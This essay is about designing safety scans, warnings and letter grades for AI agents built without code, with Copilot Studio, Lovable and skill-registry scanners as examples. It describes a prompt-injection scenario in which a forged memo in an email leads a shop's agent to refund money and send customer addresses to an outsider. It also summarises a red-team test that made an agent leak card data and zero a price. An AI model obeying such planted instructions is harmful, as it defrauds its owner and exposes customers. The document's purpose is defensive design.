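# Designing AI safety warnings and report cards for people who build agents without code

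## Building an agent without code, and the safety checks that come with it

A safety report card for an AI agent is a summary of automatic safety checks that a building tool shows to the person who made the agent. It lists the problems found, usually with a severity and a recommended fix for each, and often summarises them as a grade or a coloured badge. Many of the people who read these cards have never written a program. They build agents that answer customers, search company records and spend money, and they often publish them without asking anyone. The card has to prompt these readers to fix flaws without persuading them that an agent with no reported flaws is safe.

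An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. A chatbot only produces text, but in an agent some of that text is a request to other software, such as to find order 4417, send a reply or refund £60. Surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then requests the next step or finishes. A tool connection (Microsoft calls it a "connector") links the agent to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a payment system. A connection to a private service needs an account to sign in with, and the agent can do only what that account is allowed to do there.

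A no-code builder is someone who assembles an agent from menus, plain-language instructions and ready-made connections. Tools for this include Microsoft Copilot Studio, whose documentation calls these people "makers", and OpenAI's Agent Builder. The AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry, a snapshot from 2025, describes a visual canvas for laying out an agent's steps and reports finding no published safety evaluation or outside test of the product. In vibe coding, a related practice, people describe an application in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. Unlike no-code building, this leaves code that somebody can inspect. Microsoft acknowledges in *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* that platforms like its own let non-technical people deploy agents with no central security review.

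### The bicycle shop agent

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop builds a support agent in Copilot Studio. The agent reads the shop's inbox, looks up orders and issues refunds, and customers can also chat with it through a link on the shop's website. To build it, the owner writes a page of instructions in plain English, picks a mailbox, an order database and a payment service from a menu, and presses Publish. The settings in this example are real. The owner has made four safety decisions, perhaps without realising that any of them affected safety.

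The owner first had to decide who could use the agent. Customers have no accounts with the shop, so the owner chose "No authentication". Microsoft cautions that this setting lets anyone with the link use the agent. People also choose it for reasons unrelated to customers. The SPGuides tutorial *Copilot Studio Demo Website Authentication Error* recommends it to fix an error message on a test page, then adds that the agent is now public and should hold no sensitive business data.

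A connection can use the account of whoever is talking to the agent or the account of the agent's maker. With the maker's account, Microsoft explains, a user may be able to retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker has permission for. The shop owner had almost no choice but to use the maker's account, because the agent had to start work by itself when an email arrived. That depends on what Microsoft calls an event trigger, and according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a trigger can use only the maker's credentials. Every action that needs a login must use them too if the agent is to run unattended. The design is ordinary enough that Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a workshop for beginners, teaches people to build an agent that reacts to new mail in a monitored inbox.

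Other makers reach the same setting by trial and error. On a Microsoft help forum, Duffy (2026) wrote that he wanted colleagues to get answers from a company database to which he had read-only access. He switched the connection to maker-provided credentials on a coworker's tip and reported that it worked. The setting solved his connection problem, but a security scan would flag it as a risk.

The last two decisions concern what the agent may read and what it may do. The owner connected the inbox, which lets the agent read text from anyone who knows the shop's email address. The owner also connected the payment service, which lets the agent move money. Unless the owner set a limit, the model fills in the amount.

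These decisions matter together because of prompt injection, in which text in a message or document is wrongly treated by an agent as an instruction. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the customer's e-mail as text in the same stream, and it cannot reliably distinguish which words carry authority. Suppose a stranger e-mails the shop with a question about a brake cable. Further down, a passage written like an office memo says that order 4417 qualifies for a full refund and that the agent should forward recent customer addresses to an outside mailbox. If the model treats the memo as an instruction, the agent calls the refund tool and then the mail tool. Both calls go through because the owner's account is authorized to make them, so the stranger doesn't need to steal a password. Requiring customers to sign in would close the chat link to outsiders, but they could still e-mail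 the inbox.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test on an agent much like this one. The security company's researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, loaded it with made-up customer records and gave it restrictive instructions. With a few typed messages, they got it to reveal other customers' card details and cut the price of a trip to $0. The agent could change the price because it had permission to update reservations so that customers could change their dates, and the price was a field in the same record. Tenable sells protection against such attacks and tested only one agent, which it had built itself, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that written instructions, the safeguard no-code builders know best how to add, are a weak barrier.

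### Copilot Studio's scan

Copilot Studio checks an agent's settings automatically and warns the maker before publication. Microsoft gives the reasoning in its documentation: agents start out secure, but makers can change the defaults "without knowing the risk". Three changes set off a warning:

- The maker selects "No authentication". The default requires users to sign in with a Microsoft account.
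- The maker lets a connection run on maker-provided credentials. The default is the user's own.
- The maker shares the agent with everyone in the organisation. The default is nobody.

The first two describe the bicycle shop. Its owner would see a warning when choosing the setting and again when publishing. The owner would also see a reminder, shown only for agents with event triggers, that users might access data or prompt actions through the author's credentials.

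The owner can then publish anyway. Microsoft says the authentication warning is meant to make sure that this choice is intentional. An administrator, who in a small shop is quite possibly the owner, can remove the choice by setting a policy that blocks agents without sign-in.

A newer feature, still in preview, comes closer to a report card. It gathers an agent's issues on the overview page, with a count for each severity and a badge for the whole agent. Microsoft defines three severities. A "Blocking" issue prevents publication or normal operation, a "Warning" does not block the agent but might affect its behaviour or its compliance with rules, and "Info" is advice. A table behind the badge lists each issue with a short message, its source, whether it affects the draft or the published agent, and the action that would resolve it, if there is one. The badge turns green and reads "ready" when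 there are no blocking issues or warnings.

After publication the maker sees another label. Microsoft's *Agent runtime protection status* lists its possible values as "Protected", with a green shield, "Needs review" and "Unknown". Microsoft announced the feature as a way of giving makers confidence that their agents are secure. The label can change to "Needs review" if authentication is inadequate or the agent breaches the organisation's policies. The shop agent would presumably get that label, since anyone can open it. If the owner switched on sign-in and broke no policy, the label should change to "Protected", although the agent would still be reading strangers' mail and refunding money from the owner's account. The shield reflects some protection, because Microsoft also runs threat detection on every published agent and blocks some attacks as they arrive. But the label sums up only a few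 settings and signals, and nobody has checked whether this agent should be able to refund £2,000 because of an e-mail.

### Ten common misconfigurations

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft Defender, the company's security division, published a list of ten mistakes they keep finding in real organisations' agents. For each mistake, Microsoft names the Copilot Studio controls that reduce the risk. The automatic scan is one of the controls for three of the ten.

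| Misconfiguration | What it means | Scan warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sharing | Everyone in the organisation, or a large group, can use the agent | Yes |
| No authentication | Anyone with the link can use the agent | Yes |
| Risky web requests | The agent contacts web addresses directly and bypasses the safeguards of ready-made connections | No |
| E-mail that can carry data out | The model chooses the recipients, or the agent writes to outside addresses | No |
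| Dormant agents and connections | Nobody uses them, but they still work | No |
| Maker's credentials | Every user acts with the maker's permissions | Yes |
| Hard-coded credentials | A password or access key sits in plain text inside the agent | No |
| Unreviewed MCP tools | The agent has tools attached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software, and nobody checks them | No |
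| Missing instructions | The model plans its own steps without a written purpose | No |
| Orphaned agents | The responsible person has left | No |

For the other seven, Microsoft relies mostly on protection while the agent runs and on administrators, who can restrict connections and look through an inventory of agents. For some, it relies on advice in a welcome message. Outgoing e-mail, one of the seven, should worry the bicycle shop most. Microsoft's recommended measures for it include having a person approve high-risk operations. The owner could well use this for refunds, but the documented scan would not prompt the owner to add it.

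The same article applies the list to a help desk agent. Someone on a support team connects the agent to a company database to improve its answers, then decides that it needs no authentication because only colleagues will use it. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten risks. The researchers add that security teams are rarely alerted when someone creates such an agent. They give no figures for how common each mistake is, so the order of the list doesn't show which risks a report card should emphasize.

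Microsoft's explanations of how the mistakes arise are still useful. Makers turn off authentication for a test and forget to turn it back on, or paste in an access key while debugging. They also use their own account because some tools do so by default. This last explanation is hard to reconcile with the scan's premise that the defaults are safe and that danger begins when a maker changes one.

### From warning to repair

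A correct warning about a serious flaw helps only if somebody changes a setting, and it can fail at several points before that. Researchers studying warnings on products such as pesticides recognised this long before agents existed. Wogalter (2002) presents the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, in which a message travels from a source through a channel to a person, who must pay attention to it and understand it. The person's attitudes, beliefs and motivation then determine whether their behaviour changes. *Preface to the Special Issue*, a 2010 overview of warnings research by Mayhorn and Wogalter, divides attention into two stages, in which a reader switches to the warning and then stays with it long enough to take it in. Processing continues to the next stage only if nothing blocks it.

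In 2008 the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor adapted the C-HIP model to computer security in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*. She defines a warning as a communication that alerts people to take immediate action to avoid a hazard. She added a component called capabilities because she had seen people blamed for security failures when the task was beyond them. She also pointed out two gaps at the end of the process. People may know what to do but be unable to find the menu item for it, or they may do it but be unable to tell whether it worked.

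Together, the two models give five conditions for a warning to work: the reader notices it, understands it, believes it, finds it worth acting on, and is able to act. The bicycle shop's owner could fail to meet any of them. The owner is about to press Publish and may click past the coloured box without reading it. The box mentions "maker-provided credentials", a term the owner may not understand. Even if the owner works out that strangers could use the shop's login, the risk may be hard to believe after an afternoon of test messages in which the agent behaved perfectly. Acting on the warning would also create a problem, because with user credentials customers would have to sign in to the shop's own order system, where they have no accounts.

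The last condition may be the worst, because the safe setting is unavailable for an agent that starts when mail arrives. Microsoft warns administrators that if they forbid maker-provided credentials, agents that run in the background will fail. Switching to end-user credentials, the obvious fix, would therefore stop the agent from working, and the owner would be right to reject it. Better fixes include requiring approval for each refund, capping the amount, or running the agent on a separate account that can see orders and little else. If a warning names only the dangerous setting, the owner has to think of these fixes alone.

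Losses along the chain multiply. The following figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 builders receive a warning about a real flaw. Of these, 80% notice it. Of those who notice, 60% understand it; of those who understand, 80% believe it; and of those who believe it, 50% find the repair worth the trouble and manage to carry it out. The share who end up with a repaired agent is

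0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.192, or about 0.19.

That is 192 builders out of 1,000, although no single step lost more than half of the people who reached it. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so effort helps most at the step that loses the largest share of builders. If the designer makes the warning impossible to overlook, raising the first figure to 1.0, the result rises only to 0.24. If every builder who believes the warning makes the repair, the result doubles to 0.38.

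Cranor cautions that her framework is not a strict sequence and that people skip or repeat steps. A builder might obey a warning without understanding it, and then the multiplication gives too low a figure. Real figures for no-code builders are hard to find. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a March 2026 workshop of thirty experts and observe that researchers have not yet systematically examined agents from the standpoint of users' security and privacy.

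*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with AI coding agents and must approve some of the agents' actions. Of 201 respondents, 147 (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. After adjustment for how much and how long respondents had used agents, those who knew of one had 2.76 times the odds of less careful approval (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). These are survey answers about approving actions one at a time, and heavy users may differ from light ones in ways that the adjustment missed. I would not expect awareness to make people careless, but the result suggests that a report card needs to do more than tell builders that agents can go wrong.

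### Neither a browser user nor a programmer

One of Cranor's examples is the web browser's warning about a fraudulent site. Someone who ignores that warning mostly puts their own password or money at risk. The shop owner building an agent without code risks the shop's money, but also the names and addresses of customers, who never saw the warning and had no say in the decision. A message that appeals only to the reader's own safety may therefore leave out most of the harm. The shop owner's decision also lasts longer. A browser user decides about one page and can usually leave it easily, whereas pressing Publish once covers every email the agent will read from then on, and backing out means giving up a feature the owner has just spent a day building.

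A programmer who gets a warning can look at the cause. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that when people build software with AI, experienced developers may be able to inspect and validate the code, while people with little programming knowledge may have difficulty identifying its vulnerabilities. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) calls the resulting problem "responsibility misalignment". The AI does most of the design and construction, but a user who can't judge the security of the result is still responsible for reviewing it. The study concerns generated applications, but the mismatch is at least as great for a builder who works through menus and has no code to show a more knowledgeable friend.

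Checklists written for professionals do not fill the gap. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, written for security practitioners, asks whether an agent has its own identity with "well-scoped credentials". That is the right question about the bicycle shop, but the owner would probably not recognise that it refers to the shop's login. Jenkins and colleagues argue that to oversee an agent effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The shop owner can switch the agent off at any time without permission. But the flaw is hard to spot because it lies in the combination of an inbox open to strangers, a refund tool and a personal login, and each of these is on a different settings page, where it looks ordinary.

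## What an automatic scan can and cannot find

A scan that checks one setting at a time can miss a danger that comes from several settings together, as in the bicycle shop's agent. Another kind of scan might do better, depending on what it inspects. Agent-building tools and add-on stores mostly rely on four kinds of check.

### Four kinds of check

A settings rule compares a stored value with the values that a platform's engineers consider risky. Copilot Studio's three warnings work this way. A rule is dependable because it gives the same result every time and rarely misreads a setting. But it can only catch problems that somebody foresaw and that show up in a stored value. A rule can detect that the shop's agent uses the owner's login, but it can't determine whether that login should be able to refund £2,000, because that depends on the shop and isn't recorded in any setting.

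Pattern matching, which programmers call static analysis, searches text and code without running it, looking for patterns such as strings shaped like access keys or commands that delete files. It could catch a password that the owner had pasted into the agent's instructions, a mistake on Microsoft's list that Copilot Studio's documented scan does not cover. Purpose is harder to detect, because a thief and the shop's newsletter tool might use the same line to send customer records to an outside address.

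A malware reputation check compares files and web addresses with ones that security companies already know. VirusTotal, for example, combines the verdicts of roughly seventy antivirus engines and reputation services (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). This works well for known malware. The bicycle shop's agent contains no program file, so it would pass, but the result would reveal almost nothing about the agent.

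In the fourth kind of check, a language model reads the agent's instructions, its permissions and sometimes its code, and reports what looks dangerous. A model could notice that strangers can write to an agent that refunds money, and explain the risk in plain English. But a model's judgement is less predictable than a rule. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested one such checker with several models. With DeepSeek-V4, the checker found about 90% of the malicious add-ons in each of two datasets, while with GPT-5.4 it found 66% in one and all of them in the other.

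Many products combine these methods. The vibe-coding platform Replit says in *Agent security scans* that it first maps an application's entry points and data flows, then runs pattern-matching tools, and then evaluates those tools' findings in the context of the application.

All four kinds of check can finish without running the agent. But the behaviour of the shop's agent depends on e-mails that nobody has written yet and on how the model responds to them. Koc and colleagues call this behaviour the runtime layer and say that none of the scanners they studied fully observes it. They consider it most accurate to run an add-on in an isolated test environment and record what it does, but expensive to do this for a large public catalogue. A test run also covers only the situations that the tester tried.

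### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Agent skills offer the best evidence of how much these methods' results differ for the same object. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user adds to an agent to let it do a new task. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenClaw's foundation or the chip company NVIDIA, took a snapshot of the registry on 31 May 2026 that contains 67,453 skills with results from three scanners. One of them, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, combines pattern matching with a language model.

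| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, known malware, reputation of web addresses | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and descriptive data | 32,856 | 48.7% |

The scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had flags from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 of the same skills, or 0.69% of the registry. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

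The overlap is low partly because the scanners flagged very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, while static analysis flagged only a fifteenth. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, instead of 79% of them, the two would have overlapped on just 13.5% of their combined flags. Static analysis and VirusTotal are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, but they still overlapped on only 6.5%. Agreement also stays low after correcting for chance. No pair scored above 0.082 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

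The scanners disagree because they inspect different things. ClawHub gives every skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among the suspicious skills, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. Evidence for a malicious verdict is often in a bundled program file, which antivirus engines scan. A suspicious verdict usually concerns authority and disclosure, such as when a skill can do more than its description states, and antivirus engines have no signature for that. For example, one suspicious skill from a trusted OpenClaw contributor controls a Roku television device. It works as described, but it also accepts commands through channels that its description barely mentions.

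A skill can also get both a high risk score and a clean verdict. SkillSpector gave a score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, because it uses the user's existing login. ClawHub rated the skill clean because it uses the login openly and needs it for the task.

None of these percentages measures the share of malicious skills a scanner catches, because no human decided which skills were malicious. An automated reviewer produced the verdicts, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of them, and it received the scanners' results as input. A verdict that draws on VirusTotal's result will tend to agree with it. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers not to treat the verdicts as truth. The low overlap between scanners is a more reliable result because it does not depend on the verdicts.

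ClawHub has to worry about strangers who upload harmful packages, whereas a no-code builder whose agent has a problem has usually made an honest mistake. SkillSpector's checks for excessive authority are therefore more relevant to a builder's report card than a search for known malware. The overlap figures also give a designer a reason to print what the scan inspected beside its result, because "No known malware in attached files" is a much smaller claim than "safe".

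### Flags that context removes

If a scanner flags half the skills in a catalogue, either many of those skills are dangerous or many of the flags are false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Context Matters*. In March 2026 they gathered 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, and only 33 of these (0.12%) were flagged by all five.

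Failure rates also change over time. VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in the March study, compared with 7.7% in the May snapshot. The registry roughly quadrupled in size between the two, and the studies may count flags differently, so the drop does not show that skills became safer.

The researchers then examined flagged skills in the context of their GitHub projects. They drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 review had rated serious, and could retrieve the surrounding project for 2,887 of them. A language model compared each of these skills with its project's description and code. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

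That result supports the view that scanners over-report when they check a skill in isolation, but it does not show that 99.48% of the flags were wrong. The model had only short extracts from each project, and the test covered only whether the project looked malicious. Two people checked a random sample and judged all 18 available projects benign, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the projects could still be malicious. More importantly for no-code builders, an honest project can contain a dangerous mistake. The bicycle shop's website would show that its agent handles e-mail and refunds, but the agent would still be vulnerable to a forged memo.

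Some false alarms are systematic: the same harmless design sets off the same rule every time. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one from its library of 163 skills for researchers. A skill that fetches records from a scientific database may need an access key, which it reads from the computer's settings and sends to the database to sign in. A program that steals keys also reads a secret and then contacts the internet, so the scanner reports the skill as a critical problem. Three rules of this type produced 28 of the library's 34 critical findings.

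The library's maintainers checked an earlier scan by hand and concluded that none of its 33 critical findings was real. They were judging their own work, but the pattern they describe is plausible, and they acknowledge that a related rule found one real problem, since fixed. The same kind of rule would wrongly flag the bicycle shop for signing in to its own payment service. Running the scan again would not help, because every shop that takes payments this way would get the same red mark. The card could avoid this by checking where the key goes and not flagging one that is sent only to the service that issued it.

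Running the skill can settle some of these cases. *SkillSentry* (2026) presents a scanner that runs a skill in an artificial environment and monitors its effects. It checks whether an effect disappears when the skill is switched off, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. On one benchmark, scanners that used a language model or an agent to judge code and descriptions wrongly flagged between 43% and 54% of harmless skills. SkillSentry wrongly flagged about 4% and caught 96% of the harmful ones. These results come from the scanner's own developer, but the method suits agents that spend money because it tests an action against the agent's purpose.

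### Lovable's access rules

Lovable is another vibe-coding platform. Many applications built on it keep their data in Supabase, an outside database service, and the visitor's browser sends requests straight to that database. The database therefore has to restrict who can see each record, using row-level security, which consists of rules on each table such as "customers may read only their own orders". Without such rules, a stranger can read the entire table.

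In March 2025 Matt Palmer, an employee of the competing platform Replit, found that a site built with Lovable exposed its users' e-mail addresses. He and a colleague then tested the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* reports 303 poorly protected database addresses across 170 projects, about 10% of those tested. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and access keys. The test covered only homepages, so it probably missed some exposed data. Showcase projects may also differ from ordinary ones.

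Lovable released a "security scan" on 24 April 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct. If so, a rule that let everybody read everything would have passed. A month later, Palmer went back to the site, maintained by a Lovable employee, where he had found the problem. He could still read its records without logging in, and could add a record marked as paid.

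The only detailed account of how that early scan behaved comes from Palmer, who worked for a rival, and the public vulnerability records do not settle the matter. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes insufficient access rules in sites that Lovable generated and is marked "Disputed". Lovable disputes it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. This argument concerns who should have fixed the rules and does not deny the exposure. It also makes people who may never have heard of row-level security responsible for the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and still noted the dispute in its April 2026 update.

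Lovable's current scan goes further. Lovable (2026) announced in June that a scan of 10 to 15 seconds would run automatically before publication. According to Lovable's documentation, the scan now checks for database tables without per-row rules and, separately, for rules that give everyone access. It also checks for tools that outsiders can use without signing in and for software packages with known flaws.

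The automatic scan does not look for flaws in the application's own logic. Lovable offers a deeper scan for these, in which an AI model reviews all the code, usually in 3 to 13 minutes. On most plans, someone has to start this scan manually. It checks, for example, whether an action meant for administrators verifies the user's role or only that the user has signed in. Neither scan attacks the application with real requests. Builders who want such a test can connect Aikido, an outside service that charges separately.

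Lovable's documentation warns that, even after a scan, a combination of tables and rules can expose data when each rule looks fine alone, much as in the bicycle shop example. *Security view* explains that "No issues found" means only that the last scan reported none. Each result applies to one version of the project. When the project changes, old findings stay visible with a clock icon, and the builder can run the scan again. A report card for agents also needs to be tied to a version, because connecting a payment service after a scan can make an accurate result obsolete within a minute.

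Exposed data remained common in 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in a web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026 and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in. Many of these projects may have contained records meant to be public, such as a shop's catalogue. In 7,403 cases the records included e-mail addresses, which is more worrying, although a business may publish those on purpose too. The archive covers periods before and after the automatic scan launched, so the totals do not show whether the scan helped.

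### The chance of a flaw after a clean result

How reliable a clean result is depends on how many flaws the scan misses and how common flaws are. As an invented example, suppose a platform hosts 1,000 agents and 20% of them have a serious flaw. Its scan catches 60% of the flawed agents and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

- Of the 200 flawed agents, the scan flags 120 and passes 80.
- Of the 800 sound agents, it flags 80 and passes 720.

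The scan therefore gives 800 agents a clean result, and 80 of them have a serious flaw. An agent with a clean result still has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, down from 20% before the scan. Of the 200 flagged agents, 80 are sound, so 40% of the flags are false.

If the scan catches only 20% of flawed agents and everything else stays the same, it passes 160 flawed agents along with the 720 sound ones. The chance of a flaw after a clean result is then 160 out of 880, or about 18%, barely lower than the 20% chance before the scan, yet the builder sees the same green mark. Of the 120 flags, 80 are false, or about 67%.

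In general, let *p* be the share of agents with a flaw, *c* the share of flawed agents that the scan catches and *f* the share of sound agents that it wrongly flags. Then

chance of a flaw after a clean result = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The two catch rates in the example are close to measured ones. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners' results on OpenClaw skills with reference judgements for 276 cases. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, and between 25% and 49% of their flags were false. Of the skills that none of the three flagged, 24% deserved a flag according to the reference judgements. These are rough estimates because the sample is small, but they suggest that a skill can still pose a considerable risk when three scanners have found nothing.

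Benchmark results vary much more widely. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a version of Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless skills but caught just 6.5% of malicious ones. Another version, which used a language model, caught 97% on the benchmark in *SkillSentry*, where scanners of its type wrongly flagged roughly half of the harmless skills. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that, with the strongest models, its scanner did better on that same benchmark, catching nearly every malicious skill and scoring above 0.98 on F1, a measure that falls when a scanner misses flaws or raises false alarms. This is good evidence that review by a language model can work well, though the same team built both the scanner and the benchmark.

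A scanner that scores well on one collection of skills may score lower on another. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that one pattern-matching scanner caught between 54% and 99% of malicious skills, depending on the dataset. Some benchmark labels are also wrong. The study attributed 65 apparent misses to six mislabelled skills.

The table applies the formula to several of these rates. The share of flawed agents is an assumption in every row.

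| Agents with a flaw | Flawed agents caught | Sound agents wrongly flagged | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 67% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 19% | 20% |
| 20% | 97% | 50% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 91% | 60% | 10% | 82% | 2% |

The cautious scanner in the third row seldom gives a false warning, but its clean result is nearly worthless. The scanner in the fourth row gives a very informative clean result, but most of its warnings are wrong, which can teach builders to ignore them. No threshold setting provides both advantages. Getting both requires a better scanner or more information about what the agent is for.

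The 91% in the last row comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, which found at least one vulnerability in 182 of 200 published applications. That count includes minor flaws and concerns generated code, so the share of no-code agents with serious flaws could be far lower. The row shows that even a decent scan offers little reassurance when most agents have flaws. The same audit also measured false alarms. AI reviewers reported 2,125 distinct candidate flaws, of which 1,186 (56%) held up after automated checks and review by two people.

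None of these rates comes from agents built in a no-code tool. A platform could measure its own, as *SkillAudit* (2026) did for a pattern-matching scanner. Experts planted flaws in 29 skills, for a total of 186 known problems. The scanner found 90.9% of them but over-reported minor ones. A similar test for no-code agents would have to include flaws that arise from combinations, such as a public inbox connected to a refund tool. The result would still somewhat overstate how much the scanner finds, because experts can only plant flaws they have thought of.

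## Turning findings into a letter grade

Scan results are long, technical and partly wrong, so many tools reduce them to a letter. The formula behind the letter can matter as much as the findings. Suppose a platform runs 20 checks on the bicycle shop's agent. The agent passes 17 and fails three:

- Anyone can ask the agent for a refund, and it needs no approval and has no limit (critical).
- The agent acts through the owner's account (serious).
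- The agent can send e-mail to any address (serious).

This example uses invented checks and severities. The grades follow the familiar school scale, with an A from 90%, a B from 80%, a C from 70%, a D from 60%, and an F below 60%.

### Three formulas

The simplest grade is the share of checks passed. The shop agent scores 17/20, or 85%, which is a B. The owner would probably take that as good news, even though a stranger could take the shop's money. The formula gives an open refund tool the same weight as a missing description. Adding easy checks also raises the grade. If the platform adds ten and the agent passes them all, its score rises to 27/30, or 90%, which is an A, even though the agent hasn't changed.

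A weighted average gives serious checks more influence:

score = total weight of the checks passed / total weight of all checks.

Suppose the 20 checks consist of two critical ones with a weight of 10, six serious ones with a weight of 5 and twelve minor ones with a weight of 1. The total weight is 62. The agent loses 20 for its three failures, which leaves 42/62, or 68%, a D. This grade is more accurate, but adding the ten easy checks would still raise the score to 52/72, or 72%, a C.

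Averages can also make the lowest grade almost unreachable. Telivy's *Understanding Your Internal Security Scan Report* describes a weighted average of section scores that run from 1 (most secure) to 4 (least secure). A company gets an F only if its average is 4, which requires a 4 in every section, so a company with one disastrous section and several good ones cannot get an F.

The third formula puts a ceiling on the grade according to the worst finding:

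final grade = the lower of the calculated grade and the ceiling.

Suppose a critical finding caps the grade at F, a serious one caps it at C, and a minor one doesn't cap it. The shop agent then gets an F no matter how many easy checks it passes. Copilot Studio's preview badge follows a similar rule.

| Formula | 20 checks | With ten easy checks added | 20 checks, after the owner fixes only the refund flaw |
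|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed | 85%, B | 90%, A | 90%, A |
| Weighted average | 68%, D | 72%, C | 84%, B |
| Share passed, with a ceiling | F | F | C |

Some rating companies choose a compromise. Rankiteo uses a geometric mean for part of its score, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one weak area lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. If four of five equally important areas score 100 and the fifth scores 10, the ordinary average is 82, a B, and the geometric mean is 63, a D. However, the calculation would be hard for a reader to reconstruct, and a builder who wants to know why the agent got a D should get a simpler explanation.

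A ceiling is easy to explain ("F, because anyone can request a refund"), but it means a single false alarm can fail an agent. Some of the scientific skills described earlier would have failed just for signing in to a database. The platform should therefore reserve the ceiling for findings it can confirm. The refund flaw qualifies because open access, the connected refund tool and the missing approval step are all stored settings that a rule can check together.

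That combination should also determine the severity. Missing sign-in hardly matters on an agent that only gives out a shop's opening hours, but it is critical on one that pays refunds. Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026) describes a similar change that the security company made in August 2026. Its score for AI models combines how often attacks succeed with how much damage a successful one could do. SecurityScorecard goes further and says its letter grades correspond to the likelihood that an organisation will suffer a breach. A no-code platform would need records of what later happened to its agents before it could honestly claim the same.

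A ceiling also hides partial progress. An owner who restricts outgoing e-mail but leaves refunds open has made the agent safer but still sees an F. The card can show which finding holds the grade down and what the grade would be if the owner fixed it.

### Cut-offs, missing checks and edits

New York City's restaurant grades show how cut-offs can produce odd results. Inspectors add up points for violations, so a lower score is better. Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2015) explain in *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* that a public health hazard, such as food at the wrong temperature, adds at least 7 points, a critical violation at least 5 and a general one at least 2. The most extreme hazard adds 11. A score of up to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C.

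Under this scoring system, a restaurant with one hazard of the worst kind can keep its A, while one with seven general violations gets a B. In a real emergency, the city can close the restaurant regardless of its score. A points system without such an override would be a poor way to grade an agent that can spend money.

Cut-offs also affect where people put their effort. A restaurant with 14 points has a strong reason to dispute one of them, and Meltzer and colleagues report that restaurants with a B or C became much more likely to win a better score at a hearing after the city introduced letters. A builder with 89% would have a similar reason to pass the easiest remaining check, perhaps by filling in a description, and leave the hard one alone. If the worst finding sets a ceiling on the grade, the builder has to deal with that finding to get a better letter.

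A scan may also be unable to complete some checks. Suppose it cannot read the shop's payment settings, so four of the 20 checks, including the one on refunds, return no result. The agent passes 14 of the other checks and fails two. If the platform ignores the missing checks, the agent scores 14/16, or 88%, a B. If it counts them as passes, the agent scores 90%, an A, and if it counts them as failures, 70%, a C. The ceiling gives no protection here, because it rises from F to C when the scan cannot check the refund tool.

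The safest course is to withhold the letter whenever a check that could have triggered an F did not run. The card would read "Not assessed: we could not see whether refunds have a limit", followed by the findings from the checks that did run. The reason has to appear next to the label. In New York, a restaurant contesting a B or C may post a "Grade Pending" card until its hearing, and a passer-by could think the kitchen has not been inspected yet. A builder with something to hide could likewise prefer an unexplained "Not assessed" to a low grade.

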